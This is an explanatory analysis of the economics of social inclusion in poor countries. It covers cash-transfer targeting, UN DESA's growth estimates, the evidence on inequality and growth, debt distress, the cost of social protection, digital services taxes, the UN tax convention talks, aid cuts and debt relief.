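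Targeting errors are a more serious problem. In most poor countries, officials don't know what informal workers earn, so they estimate it from possessions such as a radio or a metal roof. In the Bangladeshi study of mobile phone data, a survey of this kind missed nearly half of the poorest households. Alatas and colleagues (2012) compared methods in 640 Indonesian villages and neighbourhoods. A formula based on possessions misclassified about 30 per cent of households. Meetings at which residents ranked each other misclassified slightly more, but residents were much more satisfied with them.

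Paying everyone avoids targeting errors but gives each household less. Suppose 200 of 1,000 households are poor and the government has $10,000 a month. If it pays everyone, each household gets $10 and poor households receive $2,000 in total. If it pays $50 each to 200 households and only half of these are poor, poor households receive $5,000 in total, but 100 poor households get nothing. Hanna and Olken (2018) made this comparison with data from Indonesia and Peru and concluded that targeting did more for the poor despite its mistakes. Benefits for children or older people are a compromise, since age is much easier to check than income.

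Cash payments could also push up prices, which would hurt people who don't receive the money. In the Kenyan experiment, prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent on average, although the payments amounted to over 15 per cent of the local economy. Many shops and mills had been short of customers and could sell more without raising prices.

Cash benefits may raise food prices in remote places. Filmer and colleagues (2023) found that a cash programme in the Philippines raised the prices of eggs and other fresh, protein-rich foods in villages where many families received it. Children in those families were better nourished, but stunting (being very short for one's age) rose by more than 10 percentage points among young children in other families. In Mexico, Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019) found that food deliveries lowered local prices, while cash had little effect on them. Where traders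 can't easily bring in more food, a government could provide some of the benefit as food.

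## Whether delaying inclusion costs economic output

Trials of training courses and cash benefits measure effects on participants and, at best, their neighbours, but UN DESA also makes two claims about whole economies. It says that countries that delay investment in social protection by ten years end up with about 12 per cent less output than countries that invest early, and that bringing young people into work could raise GDP by 9.6 per cent over the next decade. Inter Press Service reports both estimates and Xinhua reports the first. Neither outlet gives the model, the countries or the year behind the 12 per cent figure.

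### The estimates as yearly growth

If one country's output falls 12 per cent behind another's at an even pace over T years, the ratio of its output to the other's is multiplied by 0.88^(1/T) each year. Over ten years, that multiplier is 0.987, which means the country grows about 1.3 percentage points less a year.

| Estimate | Time to build up | Difference in yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 12% less output | 10 years | 1.3 points |
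| 12% less output | 25 years | 0.5 points |
| 9.6% more output | 10 years | 0.9 points |

In January, UN DESA forecast that the world economy would grow by about 2.7 per cent in 2026, according to Citizen Portal's *UN launches World Economic Situation and Prospects 2026* (2026). At that rate, an economy grows by 31 per cent in ten years, but with 1.3 points less growth a year it grows by only 15 per cent. A delay that opened the gap within ten years would halve a typical country's growth over that period, which is a very large effect for one area of policy.

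Half a point a year over 25 years sounds more plausible, but it produces a 12 per cent gap only if delay does lasting harm, so that the late investor gains less from the same spending. Suppose social protection adds half a point to growth from the year a country starts investing, and one country starts ten years before another. The early investor is about 5 per cent ahead when the late investor starts. If both then grow equally fast, the gap stays at 5 per cent. Without such harm, a 12 per cent gap requires the investment to add about 1.3 points a year over some ten-year period, even if the benefits arrive only when today's children start work. Lasting harm from delay would be the national equivalent of UN DESA's claim that people who are left out find it harder to catch up.

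Most estimates of the return on social spending are too low to imply a 12 per cent gain in output. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) reports that spending an extra 1 per cent of GDP on social protection would return 0.7 to 1.9 times its value in eight countries, including Colombia, Costa Rica and Ghana (*Investments in social protection*, 2021). At those rates, a country would have to spend an extra 6 to 17 per cent of GDP to raise its output by 12 per cent.

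The ILO found a higher return in Nepal, where each extra rupee spent on social protection added 2.56 rupees to GDP after a year and a half. This is close to the 2.5 that Egger and colleagues estimated for the Kenyan cash grants. Nepal would still need to increase spending by nearly 5 per cent of GDP. The data cover 2005 to 2018, which included a major earthquake and the end of a civil war, so spending and output may have moved together for other reasons.

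These returns mostly come from the first few years, when families spend the money and shops hire more staff. They leave out most of the extra income children earn later because they stayed in school. That income is a better argument for a large effect, but most of it comes only after a decade or more.

### Whether youth employment could add 9.6 per cent

The 9.6 per cent must come on top of the growth that would happen anyway, since an economy growing at 2.7 per cent a year gains that much in less than four years.

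According to Global Issues, 257 million young people, a fifth of their age group, were not in employment, education or training in 2025. Employing all of them would enlarge the world's workforce of 3.6 billion by 7 per cent. If they produced half as much as the average worker, and employers bought enough equipment for them, output would rise by 3.6 per cent. The gain could grow over a decade, because people who start work early have more experience in their thirties. Even if it doubled, it would be about 7 per cent, and that assumes all 257 million take jobs, although some are too ill to work or have small children.

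The estimate is more plausible for a country with very high youth unemployment. In early 2025, South Africa had about 3.8 million young people not in employment, education or training, and 16.8 million workers. On the same assumptions, employing all of these young people would raise output by 11 per cent.

Employers would also have to create the jobs. Alexander De Croo, head of the UN Development Programme, expects 1.2 billion young people in developing countries to enter the labour market over the next 15 years but only 400 million to find jobs, according to UN News' *800 million young people face a future without jobs* (2026). Training courses in these countries have raised employment by only two or three percentage points. The 9.6 per cent is therefore better read as a measure of what youth joblessness costs than as a forecast of what any known programme would achieve.

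### Where the extra output would come from

The simplest channel that UN DESA lists is a larger workforce, because more people at work produce more. But GDP overstates this gain when someone gives up unpaid work to take a job. If a mother starts work in a shop and pays a neighbour to look after her children, GDP rises by both wages, even though the childcare is not new.

Matching people to jobs that suit them better can raise output without anyone working more. Suppose a workshop needs a designer and a bookkeeper. Amina would produce $100 a day as the designer or $50 as the bookkeeper, and Tom would produce $60 or $45. If the owner lets only men design, Tom designs, Amina keeps the books, and the workshop produces $110 a day. If they swap jobs, it produces $145, nearly a third more.

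Inclusion may also bring large gains from innovation. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked American patents to tax records and found that children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. If women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth, the United States would have four times as many inventors.

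Estimates for separate channels can't simply be added together. A woman who trains as an engineer and then takes her first job enlarges the workforce, adds skills and improves the match between people and jobs, but the economy gains her output only once.

### What the United States gained from lower barriers

White men made up 94 per cent of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62 per cent in 2010. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much such changes added to output. It cites Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, who finished third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952 and could only get a job as a legal secretary.

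The model assumes that the innate talent of women and Black men, relative to that of white men, did not change over those 50 years, so something else must explain why so many more of them became lawyers. It allows for preferences and social norms, obstacles to education and training, and discrimination by employers, which works like a tax on wages.

Wages help distinguish these explanations. If women had simply disliked legal work in 1960, firms would have had to pay the few female lawyers relatively well, but the pay gap was no smaller in skilled occupations. The economists could separate the effects of poor schooling from those of discrimination by employers by following each generation's wages as it aged, because poor schooling affects one generation for its whole working life, while discrimination affects women of all ages at the same time.

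Falling barriers explain 41.5 per cent of the growth in GDP per person between 1960 and 2010. Fewer obstacles to education and training account for 36 per cent of growth, compared with 8 per cent for reduced discrimination by employers. White women account for about four fifths of the total effect, mainly because there are so many of them. White men earned less than they would have if the barriers had stayed, because they faced more competition for the best jobs.

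The same changes explain 38 per cent of the growth in earnings per person. That growth averaged 1.8 per cent a year, so the changes added about 0.7 percentage points a year. If the 12 per cent gap opened within the decade, a ten-year delay in social protection would need to have almost twice that effect each year.

The estimate depends heavily on some of its assumptions. If people choose occupations entirely by taste and not by talent, the barriers account for only a fifth of growth in GDP per person. Counting unpaid work at home as output reduces the share from 41.5 to 33 per cent. The effect is still substantial in both cases.

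The United States has less to gain now. Hsieh and colleagues calculate that removing every barrier that remained in 2010 would have produced a one-time GDP increase of 9.9 per cent. The first reductions in a barrier bring the largest gains because they let the people whose work suits them least move to better-suited work. Countries where law or custom still keeps most women out of paid work could therefore gain more than the United States today, provided they have enough jobs.

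### Whether unequal countries grow more slowly

Other economists compare inequality with growth across many countries without examining the channels that link them. Two studies from 2014 did much to make the economic case for equality respectable. *Redistribution, Inequality, and Growth* (Ostry, Berg and Tsangarides, 2014), a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), found that countries with less inequality after taxes and benefits grew faster and for longer. A later version by Ostry, Berg and colleagues (2018) reports the same result with other methods and data, and finds that redistribution does little harm to growth.

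Federico Cingano estimated for the OECD that a rise of 0.03 in the Gini coefficient, about the average increase in member countries over two decades, lowers annual growth by 0.35 percentage points for 25 years. GDP is then 8.5 per cent lower than it would have been. This is similar in size to UN DESA's 12 per cent, but it concerns income inequality, not social protection, and a government can expand health insurance without changing the Gini coefficient much.

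The effect also seems to depend on how rich a country is. Lederman and Brueckner found that inequality reduces growth in high-income countries but increases it in low-income ones. One explanation is the cost of education. If schooling costs $300 and ten families have $200 each, none can pay for it. If the same money were divided so that two families had $600 and the others $100 each, two children could go to school. In a richer country where the average family has $400, every family could pay if incomes were equal, but inequality would keep some children out. Free schools would solve the problem in both countries, so the finding is a weak argument for keeping people unequal. But it does suggest that results from rich countries may not hold in Malawi.

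UN DESA's idea of exclusion is closer to inequality of opportunity than to income inequality. Inequality of opportunity means differences that arise from circumstances such as sex or parents' background. Carranza (2021) compared how the two affected growth in 27 European countries between 2005 and 2011. Greater income inequality reduced growth slightly, but this result depended on the method. Greater inequality of opportunity also reduced growth. The period includes the financial crisis, so the results are weak evidence about growth in normal times.

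A national average can also hide who loses. Using data on American states, van der Weide and Milanovic found that inequality is bad for the income growth of the poor but not for that of the rich.

### Which causes which

Rich countries can afford more inclusion, so wealth and inclusion could be linked even if inclusion did not raise growth. South Korea, for example, industrialised before it started its national pension. But inclusion can also come first, as in Germany, which introduced sickness insurance and pensions in the 1880s, when it was far poorer than today.

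Good government may lead to both early social protection and higher output. Suppose 50 of 100 countries are well run and produce 100 per person, while the other 50 produce 80. Forty of the well-run countries introduced social protection early, but only ten of the others did. Average output is then 96 in the countries that introduced it early and 84 in the rest, which is 12.5 per cent lower, even though social protection has no effect in this example. If UN DESA's 12 per cent figure comes from comparing such groups, its reliability depends on how well the comparison adjusts for differences in government. If it comes from a simulation, it depends on the effect built into the model.

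In its media advisory, the United Nations goes further and calls inclusion "a prerequisite" for successful transformation. Inclusion can help growth without being necessary for it, and the UN's claim is hard to reconcile with UN DESA's own ranking, in which China and the United States are among the leaders on transformation but not on inclusion.

Economists try to get around the problem with an instrument, something that affects inequality but has no other connection with growth. Easterly (2007) used how much of a country's land suited sugar cane rather than wheat. Sugar cane favoured large plantations, often worked by slaves, while wheat favoured family farms, so countries with more sugar land became more unequal. He found that inequality holds back development. But sugar cane grows in hot places where malaria is common, and disease can also keep a country poor. *Blunt Instruments* (Bazzi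 and Clemens, 2009) shows that hidden problems of this kind may have produced spurious results in a range of published growth studies.

The IMF and OECD studies used a method called system GMM, which takes its instruments from each country's own past. It uses earlier levels of inequality to predict later changes, and earlier changes to predict later levels. These instruments are often weak, meaning that they predict poorly. For example, knowing that a country's Gini coefficient was 0.40 five years ago reveals little about whether inequality will now rise or fall. Kraay's *Weak instruments in growth regressions* re-examined four studies that had used this method and reported strong harm from inequality. After allowing for weak instruments, it found the data compatible with a wide range of effects, both positive and negative.

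The opposite finding has similar weaknesses. Kristin Forbes reported in 2000 that rising inequality within countries was followed by faster growth. Roodman (2007) also re-examined that study and could not easily rule out that growth was affecting inequality. Studying the channels separately has not settled the question either. *Measuring Income Inequality and Implications for Economic Transmission Channels* (Blotevogel, Imamoglu and colleagues, 2020) found that the role of inequality varies with the measure used.

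### What better evidence would look like

The introduction of food stamps in the United States is close to a test of delay, because counties adopted the programme at different times between 1961 and 1975. Bailey, Hoynes and colleagues compared children who were under five when their county joined with those who were older. The children with early access became better educated and more self-sufficient adults, and they lived longer. Counties did not join at entirely random times, but this comparison is much more convincing than one between countries as different as Sweden and Nigeria.

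Such studies can't measure the effect on national GDP, because taxpayers in every county paid for the programme. Measuring it would require countries that expanded social protection for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects, such as a court ruling or a very close election. There are few such cases, and wars, commodity booms and other policies also affect each country's growth. An estimate like 12 per cent is therefore likely to stay very uncertain, however good the model. A range showing the result under each main assumption would be more useful.

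On this evidence, inclusion probably raises output, most clearly where it removes barriers that keep capable people out of school or skilled work. The American results make a gain of several per cent over a few decades believable, but they don't establish that postponing social protection by ten years lowers output by 12 per cent.

### If the effect on growth is small

In 1975, the economist Arthur Okun made famous an older objection to redistribution, that a society has to give up some efficiency to become more equal. In VoxEU's *Redistribution, inequality, and sustainable growth*, the IMF economists report little evidence of this "big tradeoff". Kraay's doubts about their method apply to this finding as well. If it is roughly right, though, governments can include more people without making the country poorer, and inclusion doesn't have to raise growth to be justified.

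People who are included gain even if total output does not rise. A benefit of $300 a year raises the income of a family living on $500 by 60 per cent, while a tax of the same amount takes 1 per cent from a household with an income of $30,000. GDP may stay the same, but most people would say that something had improved. GDP also does not measure a farmer's relief at knowing that she will not lose her farm after one bad harvest.

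The size of the growth effect still matters for the budget. Suppose a programme costs 2 per cent of GDP a year and the government collects 15 per cent of any extra output in tax. If the programme makes the economy 12 per cent larger, it raises 1.8 per cent of the original GDP in tax, which covers almost all of its cost. If it makes the economy 1 per cent larger, it raises only 0.15 per cent, and the government has to fund nearly all of it from other sources.

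## Who would pay: debt, taxes and aid

Governments can pay for training and social protection from taxes, aid or loans, and many of the poorest countries are short of all three. At the report's launch, Guterres warned that nearly half of these countries are in debt distress or at high risk of it. He added that interest payments now take up their largest share of revenue in a generation, according to UN News.

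### What debt distress means

A government is in debt distress if it is unable, or nearly unable, to service its debts without relief or restructuring. The IMF and the World Bank rate this risk for low-income countries by projecting each country's debt over ten years. According to their *Review of the Bank-Fund Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries* (2026), they first estimate how much debt a country can carry, based on its institutions, growth, currency reserves and the money its emigrants send home. They then compare its debt with limits for countries of similar capacity. For example, the limit on yearly payments to foreign lenders is 14 per cent of revenue for a country with weak capacity and 23 per cent for one with strong capacity.

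A country is at moderate risk if it would cross a limit only after a shock, such as a fall in export prices, and at high risk if it would cross one even without a shock. Staff can adjust the rating if they have good reasons. Cheap loans count for less than expensive ones, so an interest-free loan of $100 due in 20 years counts as about $38 of debt.

On 31 March 2026, the IMF listed 9 countries in debt distress and 23 at high risk of it, together 48 per cent of the 67 countries with a rating. This matches Guterres's "nearly half". Higher figures cover other groups of countries or use other definitions. CEPR's *The cost of debt in a time of overlapping crises* (2026), for example, counts 75 out of 119 countries, including those at moderate risk. Some of the IMF's ratings are out of date. Yemen's is from 2014, and Senegal is still listed at moderate risk, based on a rating from July 2023, before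 a new government disclosed billions of dollars in hidden debt.

Since 2018, only about 5 per cent of high-risk ratings have led to debt distress within two years, although every new case of distress had a high-risk rating beforehand. This is partly because the rating brings help. The World Bank gives grants to many high-risk countries, and most of those likely to cross a limit within five years have a reform programme with the IMF. The immediate problem for most of the 23 countries is therefore what they have to cut to keep paying their debts.

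### How interest squeezes a budget

Over the past decade, government interest payments in developing countries rose by 102 per cent, while revenues rose by 39 per cent, according to UNCTAD. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical country that initially spent 15 per cent of its revenue on interest. Its government doesn't borrow more, and its spending on schools, health care and other running costs grows as fast as revenue.

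| Millions of dollars | Ten years ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 | 1,390 |
| Interest | 150 | 303 |
| Schools | 200 | 278 |
| Health care | 100 | 139 |
| Other running costs | 400 | 556 |
| Left for roads, power lines and internet | 150 | 114 |

The money for networks falls by about a quarter, although revenue has grown by more than a third. Governments often cut investment first, because nobody loses a job when a ministry postpones a power line. To protect the networks, this government would have to spend less on teachers or nurses.

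Kenya's government spends about a third of its revenue on interest, more than it spends on education. In 2024 it tried to raise taxes but withdrew the plan after protests in which dozens of people died.

Debt Justice's *Lower-income country debt payments reach highest level since 1990* (2026) puts payments on foreign debt at an average of 19.2 per cent of revenue in 2025, more than three times the share in 2010. The campaign group's figure includes principal and interest but excludes domestic debt. Lower global interest rates have since brought some relief, but *Emerging debt challenges for developing countries* (Diwan, London and Morgan, 2026) argues that the relief hides deep fragility.

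The most quoted figure, from the United Nations, is that 3.4 billion people live in countries that spend more on interest than on health or education. It is not a reliable guide to debt distress, because over 1.4 billion of those people are in India, which spends little public money on health and borrows mostly from its own citizens in its own currency. India's debt is costly, but the country isn't close to distress.

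### What basic social protection would cost

The ILO estimates that low-income countries would need an extra 19.8 per cent of GDP a year to pay basic benefits for children, mothers of newborns, older people, people with severe disabilities and the unemployed. Adding essential health care raises the gap to 52.3 per cent of GDP, or $308.5 billion a year. De Schutter (2025), the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, concludes in *Financing social protection floors* that these countries can't afford this in the short term but that the international community can.

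Kidd, Athias and Claxton (2025), in *Universal social security is feasible in low-income countries*, argue that the ILO's 19.8 per cent estimate is far too high. Sudan alone accounts for about half of it. The ILO's calculation assumes a benefit of $5,599 a year for an older person in Sudan, which is more than nine times the country's output per person and more than the $3,949 it assumes for one in Bulgaria. With lower benefits, Kidd and his co-authors put the cost at under 4 per cent of GDP. Development Pathways' *Beyond unaffordability* (2025) later put it at 3 per cent.

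The ILO replied that it set benefits at each country's own poverty line, as its member states had agreed, and that war and hyperinflation had distorted Sudan's figures. Without Sudan, the estimate falls to about 10 per cent. The ILO also objected that its critics covered only 10 of 25 low-income countries and proposed tiny benefits. The pension they proposed for Burundi would be $34 a year, or nine cents a day.

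The critics are right about Sudan, since no country can pay pensions of nine times its output per person. But the ILO is right that a benefit far below the poverty line won't lift anyone out of poverty. The two sides are largely costing different benefits, and a government has to choose between them. The ILO also defends its 19.8 per cent figure on the grounds that EU countries spend about that much, but this is a weak argument because EU governments collect around 40 per cent of GDP in taxes and contributions, while a typical low-income government collects little more than 10 per cent.

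Low-income countries now spend 0.8 per cent of GDP on social protection. If a government raised that spending by 0.2 per cent of GDP each year, it could pay for the cheaper package in 15 to 20 years. The ILO also recommends building up benefits gradually, starting with inexpensive ones such as maternity pay.

### Taxing foreign technology companies

Poor countries were slowly catching up on tax revenue before the pandemic. According to UN DESA's *Financing for Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026), the gaps between groups of countries narrowed between 2017 and 2020 but have widened since. Most of the extra revenue a poor country could raise would come from ordinary sources, such as sales taxes, property taxes and ending exemptions for favoured companies. Digital services taxes get more attention, partly because foreigners appear to pay them.

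Under long-standing international rules, a country can usually tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has an office or another fixed place of business there. An online platform can earn millions from a country without having one. A digital services tax applies to the company's sales to customers or users in that country. France charges 3 per cent, but only to companies with digital sales of more than €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France.

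Taxing sales is simple because the tax office doesn't need to know a company's profit, but it takes a larger share of profit from companies with lower profit margins. On sales of $10 million, a 3 per cent tax comes to $300,000. That is 10 per cent of profit for a company that makes 30 cents on every dollar of sales, and 60 per cent for one that makes 5 cents. Companies can also pass the tax on. Amazon raised its fees for French sellers by 3 per cent when France introduced its tax.

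Digital services taxes raise little even in rich countries. Britain's raises roughly £800 million a year, about 0.1 per cent of all tax revenue. In a poor country with a GDP of $12 billion, foreign platforms might have sales of $100 million. A 3 per cent tax on those sales would raise $3 million, while social protection at 3 per cent of GDP would cost $360 million. The tax can't pay for a welfare state now, though it could raise more if AI services supplied from abroad replace a lot of local work.

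The United States opposes digital services taxes because they fall mainly on its own companies. They typically apply only to the largest technology companies, such as Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). Supporters reply that the thresholds depend on a company's size, not its nationality. On 26 June 2026, Donald Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes such a tax. *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* (Sherter, 2026) reports that roughly half of the OECD's European members have introduced, announced or proposed one.

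Such threats have worked before. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it, and India abolished its last levy on online advertising the same year. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's earlier tariffs, so he might need another legal basis for this one. But a country such as Lesotho earns far more from selling clothes to Americans than it could ever raise from a digital tax, so it has little reason to risk the tariff.

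### The UN tax talks

Many developing countries would prefer a common tax rule to a dispute with the United States. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes the planned UN convention on tax cooperation and its two protocols, one on cross-border services and one on tax disputes. The sixth of nine negotiating sessions began in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and is due to end on 10 December. After three more sessions in 2027, the texts should go to the General Assembly that September.

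The UN Tax Convention's draft protocol on cross-border services, published in July, would let countries tax foreign providers that have no office in the country. It also covers digital services taxes and would therefore limit them, but the maximum rates are still blank, according to ICTD's *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross border services* (2026). A company could choose instead to pay tax on a "reasonable" share of its profit, but the draft has no formula for that share.

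The UN's existing model treaty has a formula for taxing digital services. It multiplies the company's local sales by its profit margin and taxes 30 per cent of the result. If a company has sales of $10 million and a margin of 30 per cent, its taxable profit is $900,000, and a tax rate of 30 per cent yields $270,000, close to the $300,000 that a 3 per cent tax on digital sales would raise. With a margin of 5 per cent, the company would pay only $45,000 under the formula.

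Negotiators also haven't decided whether the protocol would override existing tax treaties, which cover about 80 per cent of the world's trade in services. If it didn't, it would affect little of that trade overall, but it could still matter a lot to individual countries, because treaties cover on average only 43 per cent of a country's service imports. For low-income countries taken together, the share is only 11 per cent. These countries can already tax the services not covered by treaties as they like, so the protocol might reduce the tax they can charge. In return, the provider's home country would deduct that tax from its own, giving the provider less reason to pass the cost on to local customers.

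The deeper dispute is over who writes international tax rules. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, has led this work for decades. In Nairobi, Ireland spoke for all 27 EU countries and asked for a convention that complements existing agreements, with optional protocols, according to *UN tax convention* (2025), a running record of the talks by the campaign group Tax Justice Network. Kenya argued that existing standards should adapt to the convention instead. African countries also wanted to require governments to "adopt" measures against harmful tax practices, while the draft only has them "explore" such measures. Mexico, Switzerland and several EU members opposed the stronger wording.

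A revised draft of the UN tax convention, dated 16 November, left several of the most important questions open, according to *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* by the Center for Economic and Social Rights. The United States has left the talks, and a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. The convention could still help African countries tax companies from Europe or Asia, but it won't settle the dispute over American platforms.

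### Falling aid

Aid from the main donor countries fell from $215.1 billion in 2024 to $174.3 billion in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). After adjustment for inflation and exchange rates, the fall was 23.1 per cent. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 per cent and accounted for three quarters of the decline (OECD, 2026). Germany, France, Britain and Japan also gave less.

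Donors' direct aid to the least developed countries fell by about a quarter, to $23.5 billion. They spent almost as much, $23 billion, on refugees in their own countries, which also counts as aid. The OECD expects a further fall of 5.8 per cent in 2026 and no recovery by 2028. It plans to publish final figures for 2025 this month.

The $308.5 billion gap was about one and a half times total aid when De Schutter made his case, and is now nearly 1.8 times. Donors could close most of it by keeping an old promise to give 0.7 per cent of national income. They now give 0.26 per cent, and the difference is about $295 billion a year. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met the target in 2025, so finance ministers cannot rely on getting this money.

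The cheaper package would cost 4 per cent of GDP, or about $24 billion a year for all low-income countries together. That is well below the $41 billion by which aid fell in 2025, and donors could afford it even now if they gave it priority.

### Who resists debt relief

Debt relief would free money that governments already collect. Development Finance International's *Debt Relief for the SDGs* (2026) proposes halving borrowing costs for 33 countries and capping debt service at 10 per cent of revenue for 20 that are regularly hit by climate disasters. Its estimates of the savings range from $917 billion to $3.4 trillion a year, with the higher figure assuming that every developing country with high debt service takes part. The paper describes that figure as unrealistic, but even the lower one is more than five times all aid.

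Lenders resist reducing debts partly because each gains if the others accept less. Suppose a country owes ten lenders $100 million each and can repay only $600 million. If all ten accept $60 million, the country can pay. But if nine accept and the tenth insists on full payment, the country owes $640 million, more than it can repay, and some of what the nine gave up has in effect gone to the tenth. Each lender therefore waits for the others. Zambia defaulted in 2020 and needed more than three years to reach agreements with foreign governments, including China, and with its bondholders. Restructuring does help once it happens, as both Zambia and Ghana, which stopped paying in 2022, have since moved from "in distress" to "high risk".

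Most bonds issued by poor countries fall under English or New York law, and lawmakers in the UK and New York could stop a minority of lenders from refusing debt relief that most lenders accept. Investors object that weaker rights for lenders would make future loans more expensive. Some debtors avoid asking for relief because they fear losing access to loans. In 2024 Kenya borrowed at over 10 per cent to repay an older bond on time.

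Guterres also wants developing countries to have more say in the international lenders. Changing voting shares at the IMF requires 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5 per cent, can block it. Smaller steps are slow too. The IMF wants to distribute some of its own money to members so that they can pass it on to the IMF's fund for low-interest loans. The distribution requires commitments covering 90 per cent of the money, but members had promised only 43.6 per cent by March 2026, according to the IMF's *2026 Update of Resource Adequacy of the PRGT, RST* (2026).

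### What governments promised in Sevilla and Doha

In the Sevilla Commitment of July 2025, governments promised to expand lending by development banks, to extend social protection coverage by 2 percentage points a year, and to help countries that collect less than 15 per cent of GDP in tax to raise more. Between 2015 and 2023, coverage grew by about 1.2 percentage points a year. Donors repeated their target of giving 0.7 per cent of gross national income in aid. Many African governments and campaigners wanted a UN convention on sovereign debt, but creditor countries resisted, and the text promises only a process to recommend improvements. The United States withdrew before the conference.

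The Doha Political Declaration of November 2025 deals with social policy rather than money. Li Junhua, the head of UN DESA, describes it as a plan to end poverty through social protection and services, create decent jobs and fight discrimination. Governments will hold their first formal review of it in 2031.

Neither text is legally binding, so a government that ignores them risks only criticism. In February 2026, the UN's commission for social policy endorsed a resolution that repeats the Doha commitments and asks for national action, according to UN News' *UN social policy commission closes with calls to turn pledges into action* (2026). The tax talks and the review of debt ratings have also moved forward, but both began before Sevilla. On aid, governments have done the opposite of what they promised. IISD (2026) reports that in July 2026 UN DESA's statisticians were still calling on governments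 to keep their Sevilla commitments and close a $4 trillion yearly funding gap for the Sustainable Development Goals.

### Whether more money should come first

De Schutter and Guterres emphasise outside finance because the poorest countries can't raise enough themselves. Kidd and his co-authors would start with domestic budgets. They fear that inflated cost estimates lead governments to wait for aid that is unlikely to come. A state that funds its own pensions can also keep paying them if the US cuts aid after an election.

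Fadhel Kaboub, an economist who advises UN DESA, thinks both approaches miss the cause of the problem. In *The SDGs need more than financing. They need structural transformation* (2026), he traces most foreign debt to shortfalls in food, energy and manufacturing. A country that exports $1 billion of coffee and copper a year and imports $1.2 billion of goods, including a lot of wheat and diesel, has to borrow about $200 million abroad each year. If lenders cancelled all its debt, it would owe $2 billion again in ten years, plus interest. Higher taxes would not solve this directly, because people pay them in local currency and the diesel supplier wants dollars. Solar plants and better harvests would end the borrowing if they cut the import bill by $200 million.

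This explains well why some countries need relief again and again. But a country doesn't have to produce its own food and fuel. Japan imports most of both and pays for them with its export earnings. The remedy also needs finance, since a country without factories has to buy solar panels and machinery abroad. Kaboub goes too far when he writes that the present system can't achieve the goals however much money it receives. According to IISD, nearly a billion people have gained safe drinking water since 2015, and new HIV infections fell by 30 per cent between 2015 and 2024, with outside money funding much of this progress.

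The right order depends on the country. Malawi is in debt distress and its creditors have a claim on any extra tax revenue, so debt relief has to come early. Rwanda and Togo are at moderate risk of debt distress and could fund a small pension or child benefit from their own taxes now. South Sudan, with a war and few working tax offices, will depend on aid for years. All four would gain from lower import bills, but the new industries needed for that take decades to build, which is too long for a 70-year-old without a pension to wait.
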